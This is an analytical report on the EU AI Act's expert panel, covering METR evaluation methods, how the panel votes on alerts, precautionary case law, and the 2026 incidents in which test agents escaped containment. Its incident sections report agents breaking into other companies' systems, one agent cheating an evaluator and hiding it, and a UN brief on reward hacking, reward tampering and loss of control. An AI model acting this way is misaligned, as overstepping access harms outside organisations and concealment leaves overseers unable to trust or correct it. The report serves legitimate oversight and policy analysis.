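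Greater access did not remove the uncertainty either. METR found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. METR estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range around that estimate as about 1.3 to 3 times. He reads the finding as a sign that AI could be improving itself without human help within a year, though the speed-up would be much smaller at the low end of the range.

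Since *Artegodan*, courts have required an expert opinion to show how its findings lead to its conclusion. If the panel repeated a company's assurance that a model was safe, and the company's argument had a gap, the panel's opinion would have the same gap even if the model was safe. METR's practice of judging a conclusion and the argument for it separately would therefore suit the panel.

### Capabilities that outgrow the tests

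METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. Longer time horizons are harder to measure because people must first complete the tasks for comparison, and few will attempt one that takes several days.

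The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. METR (2026) had already published a note by one of the measure's main authors, who thought that many people overstated its precision. He also corrected the common misreading that a 27-hour horizon means a model can work alone for 27 hours.

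Tasks without a clear right answer are even harder to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results suggest that gains in coding do not carry over fully to work that depends on judgement. This matters for the panel because a dangerous project usually needs both coding skill and judgement. A high score on a software benchmark is much better evidence for an alert about hacking than for one about, for example, planning a long campaign of manipulation.

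Assessing models one at a time may also be a mistake. In June, METR (2026) reported that regularly assessing a whole company looked much more promising for judging misalignment risk than assessing one model at its release. An alert concerns one model, so if the danger lay in how a company supervised all its models, the panel might do better to write an opinion on the company's practices.

### Evidence that ages before it appears

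Hong and colleagues began their trial on 26 June 2025 and published it on 18 February 2026, almost eight months later. OpenAI released GPT-5 while the participants were still in the laboratory, so some of their tools changed partway through. The trial's upper limit of 2.6 applies to models from mid-2025, and the researchers warned against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon would grow about threefold between the trial's last laboratory session and its publication, and about 18-fold by November 2026. This is only a rough guide, because the doubling time is for software tasks and biological skills may improve more slowly. But a provider that cited the trial in late 2026 to show that its newest model was harmless would have to explain why the result still held.

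The fictional Tern-3 alert took 93 days from first draft to decision, less than half the time the trial needed. The panel therefore cannot wait for a trial once it suspects a model, and has to rely on existing studies.

The internet group's results, which show how hard the laboratory work is for beginners without AI, remain valid when new models are released. The test tasks can also be reused, and the panel could recommend that the Commission fund the same trial every year with current models. Members drafting an alert would then have a recent result and a trend to compare it with. Repeating the trial would be expensive, because 153 people attending 39 four-hour sessions adds up to almost 24,000 hours of paid participation, before laboratory costs.

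### What can a majority vote show?

A vote records how many members support an alert but not how large they think the risk is. Suppose all 60 members believe there is a 3 percent chance that Tern-3 will help somebody shut down a hospital within a year. If 31 of them think that chance is worth a warning and 29 do not, the result looks like a scientific split even though they agree on the science. Now suppose 40 members put the chance at 0.1 percent and vote against the alert, while 20 put it at 30 percent and vote in favour. The alert fails, and the result doesn't show that a third of the panel sees a grave danger.

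Having many members can add some confidence in the panel's judgment. If each of 60 members independently had a 60 percent chance of judging correctly, a majority of them would be right more than nine times in ten. But their judgments may not be independent, because members will often read the same few studies, and perhaps one summary by three colleagues. If everyone relies on the same flawed summary, the majority's judgment is little more reliable than one member's. Some members also share a background. According to the University of Cambridge, five work or used to work at the same research centre.

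The panel could address much of this in its rules of procedure. Alerts could include the number of votes on each side and a written minority view. Members could also give their own estimates of probability and severity before the vote, and the alert could report the median and range of each. Readers would then see whether members disagreed about the evidence or about how much risk to accept.

It would probably be a mistake for the panel to present a united front, though it may be tempted to because recorded dissent would give a provider arguments to use in court. After *Gowan*, disagreement among experts does not by itself defeat a measure. A colleague's written objection makes it harder for experts to overlook a relevant factor, as they did in the titanium dioxide case. A minority view can also help the Commission when the Commission disagrees with the panel, much as the Council used parts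 of SCAN's own analysis to justify banning virginiamycin.

### Conjecture, or the case precaution exists for?

A provider facing a restriction could use these weaknesses to challenge it. Nobody has estimated the probability of harm, test scores do not show how many injuries to expect, and the specialists in the biology trial predicted far more success than anyone achieved. Courts do not allow measures against a purely hypothetical risk. The provider could therefore argue that an alert is an educated guess rather than science, even with 31 signatures.

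The Commission would answer that the precautionary principle exists for this kind of uncertainty. The court in *Pfizer* upheld the ban on virginiamycin although nobody knew how often resistance passed from animals to people. If the Commission had to wait for a measured probability, its evidence would always concern a model the provider had already replaced. The provider also holds much of the missing information, including its usage records and internal tests, and should not benefit from the absence of information it could supply.

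Which side has the better argument depends on what evidence is missing. Tern-3 did break into the test system, and the missing evidence is mainly about exposure, as it was with virginiamycin. But if experts have found only that they cannot rule out hidden misalignment, which nobody has observed in the model, the provider has the stronger case, because nobody can prove that any product carries zero risk. METR's criticism of Anthropic's report would therefore be a good reason to investigate a model but a weak one for withdrawing it. Test results showing that the model switched off its own monitoring would strengthen the case for withdrawal.

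The severity of a possible disaster cannot make up for a lack of evidence. Otherwise the Commission could justify any ban by imagining a severe enough disaster. Severity matters once there is some scientific evidence of the risk, because people may reasonably accept a 1 percent chance of a day's disruption but refuse the same chance of an epidemic.

An alert needs less evidence than a restriction, so its drafters can be open about what they don't know. If they have twice seen a model do something dangerous but don't know why it happened or how common it is, they should say all of that in the alert and list the tests that would help answer those questions.

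## What has the panel done since its appointment?

The panel was appointed on 1 June 2026, and its first case arose within two months. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each disclosed that AI models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems. The panel discussed these incidents and helped the AI Office question two of the companies, but by early December there was no public record of a qualified alert.

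### The incidents

OpenAI's incident involved agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, an assessment by the UN-appointed Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, reports that between May and July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests compromised parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. No human directed the individual steps.

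OpenAI disclosed the breach in July. Days later, on 31 July, Anthropic said that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). On 18 September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, also describes an incident in May, when OpenAI's models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software for the Ruby programming language. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not send it the report that the AI Act required on that incident.

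The incidents may have different explanations. Judging by Google's account, its model seems to have treated real companies as part of the exercise, which a better-designed test might have prevented. OpenAI's agents also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, which a badly designed test does not fully explain. Anyone assessing the risk would need to know both how each model got out and what it did afterwards.

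### A special meeting and a set of questions

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office some documents. Constantin (2026), relying on a Euronews report, writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

The panel held a special meeting on 9 October, ten weeks after Anthropic's disclosure. The European Commission lists the meeting's subjects as loss-of-control incidents, how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told the members about the requests the Office had sent to more than 30 companies in late August. Constantin reports that these requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. One question was whether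 models ran in environments they could not break out of.

After the meeting, the panel contributed questions to the European Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission says the companies had to report every time a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices. Uuk cites a news report that the Commission also asked about signs that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. That question may have come from the panel, since the October meeting covered the subject, but the Commission has not said which questions the panel contributed.

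It is also unclear how long the members had to think about their questions. The special meeting was on a Friday, and Euronews reported the following Wednesday that the requests had gone out. If the panel contributed to those requests, its members had two or three working days. However, the Commission reportedly asked both companies for additional information in November, which may have been a second round that gave the members more time.

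The panel may not be entitled to read the companies' answers. The implementing regulation gives a rapporteur and two contributors access to documents that the panel has requested through its own procedure, but the AI Office appears to have made these requests itself, including some of the panel's questions. The Office updated panel members on its enforcement work when they met again on 23 November, but the Commission has not said whether that update included the companies' answers.

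The November meeting was the panel's second regular one and the first that members attended in person. They spent the afternoon deciding what their initial work should cover in five areas:

- methods for evaluating models;
- cyber risk;
- harmful manipulation and "socio-technical" risks, which arise from the way people and institutions use AI;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
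- loss of control.

By then, almost a quarter of the members' two-year term had passed. This slow start is unsurprising, since the members work part-time and their regulator only gained its powers in August.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and might open them that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

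### Has the panel issued an alert?

There is no public record of a qualified alert as of 6 December 2026. The panel could have issued one in confidence, because the secretariat probably has no duty to publish alerts and members must not disclose confidential information.

The Commission's publications make a secret alert on these incidents seem unlikely. The Commission says the panel contributed questions, and it had little reason to leave out an alert if one had prompted the requests. The AI Office would also have had to inform the AI Board before acting on an alert, and Uuk's summary of the Board's meeting on 18 November mentions a discussion with the panel's leaders but no alert. The summary is weak evidence, since the Office could have informed the Board another way.

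### What would an alert have added?

An alert would have required at least 31 members of the full panel to agree, in a vote, that they had reason to suspect a risk from a particular model. The panel needs no such majority to contribute questions, and outsiders cannot tell how many members supported the ones it sent.

The panel would also have had to put its reasons in writing. The questions show what members wanted to know, but not what they thought had gone wrong or how serious it was. Unlike SCAN's one-sentence reply in *Pfizer*, the questions contain no conclusion, so the Commission could not cite them as a scientific opinion if it later restricted one of these models.

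The deadline would have mattered less. If the panel had adopted an alert on 9 October, the AI Office would have had until 23 October to choose a next step. According to Euronews, the requests had already gone out by 14 October. Deciding to send them would have met the deadline, and the Office would then have had no time limit for dealing with the replies.

An alert would probably have mattered more later in the process. If the Office had acted on one, the secretariat would have had to appoint three panel members to advise the Commission on its measures. As things stand, the Commission can open proceedings, evaluate a model or order a restriction without hearing from the panel again.

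The members may still have had good reasons not to issue an alert in October. The AI Office already knew about the incidents, so it did not need an alert to start investigating. An alert must also concern a particular model, and the members may not have known enough about the models that escaped. They can reconsider if they see the companies' replies and learn something new from them.

### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during a test?

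An alert about these models might also have faced a legal objection, because all the incidents happened during training or testing, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exclusion. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the law covers such escapes, and the lawyers Constantin cites think the exemption puts testing outside the Commission's powers.

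Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. He sees the Act as product legislation, built around the moment when a company places something on the market. That makes it hard to apply to a model that no customer has used but that has entered a real company's systems.

The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, "across the entire lifecycle of the model". It considers that lifecycle to begin with the main training run and end when the provider retires the model. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission also considers the Act's rules for models to apply to agents, so the dispute is about when the rules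 apply rather than the type of AI.

The Commission's best legal argument is probably the wording of Article 55, which sets the duties for models with systemic risk. It requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would have little effect if the duties began only at release. Critics can answer that Article 55 applies only to general-purpose models, and that the Act's definition of these excludes prototypes.

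Much may therefore depend on which model escaped:

| The model that escaped | Strength of the Commission's case |
|---|---|
| Was already on sale in the EU | Strong, because the Act applies to the model and the company was only testing it further |
| Was a prototype that the company later released | Arguable, because the company should have assessed the risks from its development |
| Never reached the market | Weak, unless a court accepts that the duties start with training |

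The Commission might also point out that the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". This argument is not very convincing, because the Act uses that phrase for trials that a company deliberately sets up in the real world, not for an agent that escapes into it.

The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents took place before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained its enforcement powers, although providers' duties had already applied for a year by then. A company might also argue that the Commission cannot fine it for conduct before that date. The Commission could partly avoid this argument by focusing on what happened afterwards, such as whether the company reassessed its risks.

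Even a clear win on the law might not give the Commission a useful remedy, because it cannot withdraw a model that was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider can also say it has fixed the problem, or has shut the model down and now uses another. He would rather ask which powers can prevent the next incident. He suggests checking whether OpenAI and Anthropic are keeping the promises they made when they signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which include reassessing risks after a serious incident. He also suggests restricting a model's internet access until the provider has dealt with the safety problem.

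Both suggestions suit these incidents better than a recall does. They also require less scientific evidence, because the Commission would not have to establish how likely a catastrophe was before finding that a company broke its duty to assess risks.

### Is the EU well equipped?

On the day of the special meeting, Virkkunen told Reuters that EU rules could deal with rogue AI systems and covered a model's whole lifecycle. In the interview, which appears in Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), she rejected some technology companies' complaint that the Act was already out of date. She argued that lawmakers had anticipated new developments by requiring risk assessments, the involvement of outside experts and continued monitoring. She added that the panel's recommendations would inform the Commission's guidance to companies on evaluating their models.

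Much of the criticism concerns enforcement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports complaints within the EU about the pace of enforcement and the resources for it. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agrees with Virkkunen that the legal powers exist, but told Soares that the AI Office needs political backing, resources and technical expertise to use them.

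An open letter to EU leaders in November made a similar case. Three nonprofit organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote it with two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, they want the Commission to be able to verify what providers declare about themselves, and to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

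The RubyGems incident supports the letter's point about verification. The Act relies on companies to report serious incidents, and OpenAI did not report that one. The autumn requests also rely on companies to list their own containment failures. A company can be fined for a misleading answer, but even an honest answer would omit any escapes its monitoring missed.

Virkkunen and the letter can therefore both be right. The Commission can demand logs and test a model itself, at least if the Act applies, but it also needs people who can find what the company missed. Panel members could help decide where to look, but they do not have time to do most of the searching.

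### The UN panel's assessment

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published an assessment of the OpenAI incident before the EU panel held its special meeting. The General Assembly established the UN panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. It has no power over providers. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also sits on the EU panel, and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa.

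The panel released its brief on 21 September, about two months after OpenAI's disclosure. The evidence consisted of disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an independent investigation by METR, and wider research on AI agents.

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release about the brief, defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In it, Bengio says researchers had long warned that three conditions could together lead to loss of control: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. In his view, all three came together that summer in a real system.

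According to the panel, the immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. The brief discusses two ways training can go wrong. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, and in reward tampering it interferes with the scoring itself. More capable models may find more such loopholes and hide them better.

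The brief draws only limited conclusions from one incident and does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. The panel does not treat that uncertainty as a sign of safety, because stopping these agents does not prove that people could stop more capable ones. It describes how industries such as aviation and nuclear power handle similar problems, but makes no recommendations and leaves the choice to governments.

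Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the brief addresses the wrong question. In their view, OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal and weak limits, and the agents did what anyone should have expected. They would hold the company liable instead of looking for technical fixes to the model. They also object that the brief treats the agents' written reasoning as evidence of motives, for example when it describes agents as "willingly" risking their own reward to benefit the group. The brief defines words such as "goal" and "try" as shorthand for behaviour, but Tucker and colleagues argue that it does not keep to this definition.

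Their warning about motives is fair, but it does not affect the finding that agents broke into two companies' systems, because that finding is based on what the agents did. The choice between liability and technical fixes is a question of risk management, which the UN panel deliberately left open.

### How close is the UN brief to what EU courts require?

In some respects, the brief is closer to the assessment described in *Pfizer* and *Alpharma* than anything the EU panel has published on the incidents.

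| What the courts look for | UN brief | EU panel's public record on the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the hazard | Capable agents whose goals conflict with human intentions | Questions about every breach of containment |
| Describing it | An account of how training can produce such goals | Nothing published |
| Estimating exposure | No estimate | A question about whether the EU was affected |
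| Judging the risk | No estimate of probability or timing | Nothing published |
| Independence | The UN does not review or approve the findings | Members may not take instructions, but the Commission appoints them and helps run the secretariat |
| Transparency | The full text is public, in an unedited version | The Commission publishes short accounts of meetings |

The brief covers the first two steps of a full assessment but not the last two. According to the UN panel, exposure is hard to estimate partly because no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. The AI Office's request for a list of all containment failures could provide some of the missing data, at least for two companies. If the EU panel could read the answers, it could go further than the UN panel did.

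The Commission could cite the brief much as the Council cited the World Health Organization's work on antibiotics in *Alpharma*, but it would still need its own assessment of the model it wanted to restrict. A brief about agents in general, based on an incident at one company, would not show whether a particular model on the European market was too dangerous to sell.

The EU panel could write a similar document without an alert or a request from the Commission, because its members may prepare opinions on their own initiative. The UN experts wrote theirs in about two months, without access to confidential information. Unlike an alert, an opinion from the EU panel would normally have to be made public, at least in part.
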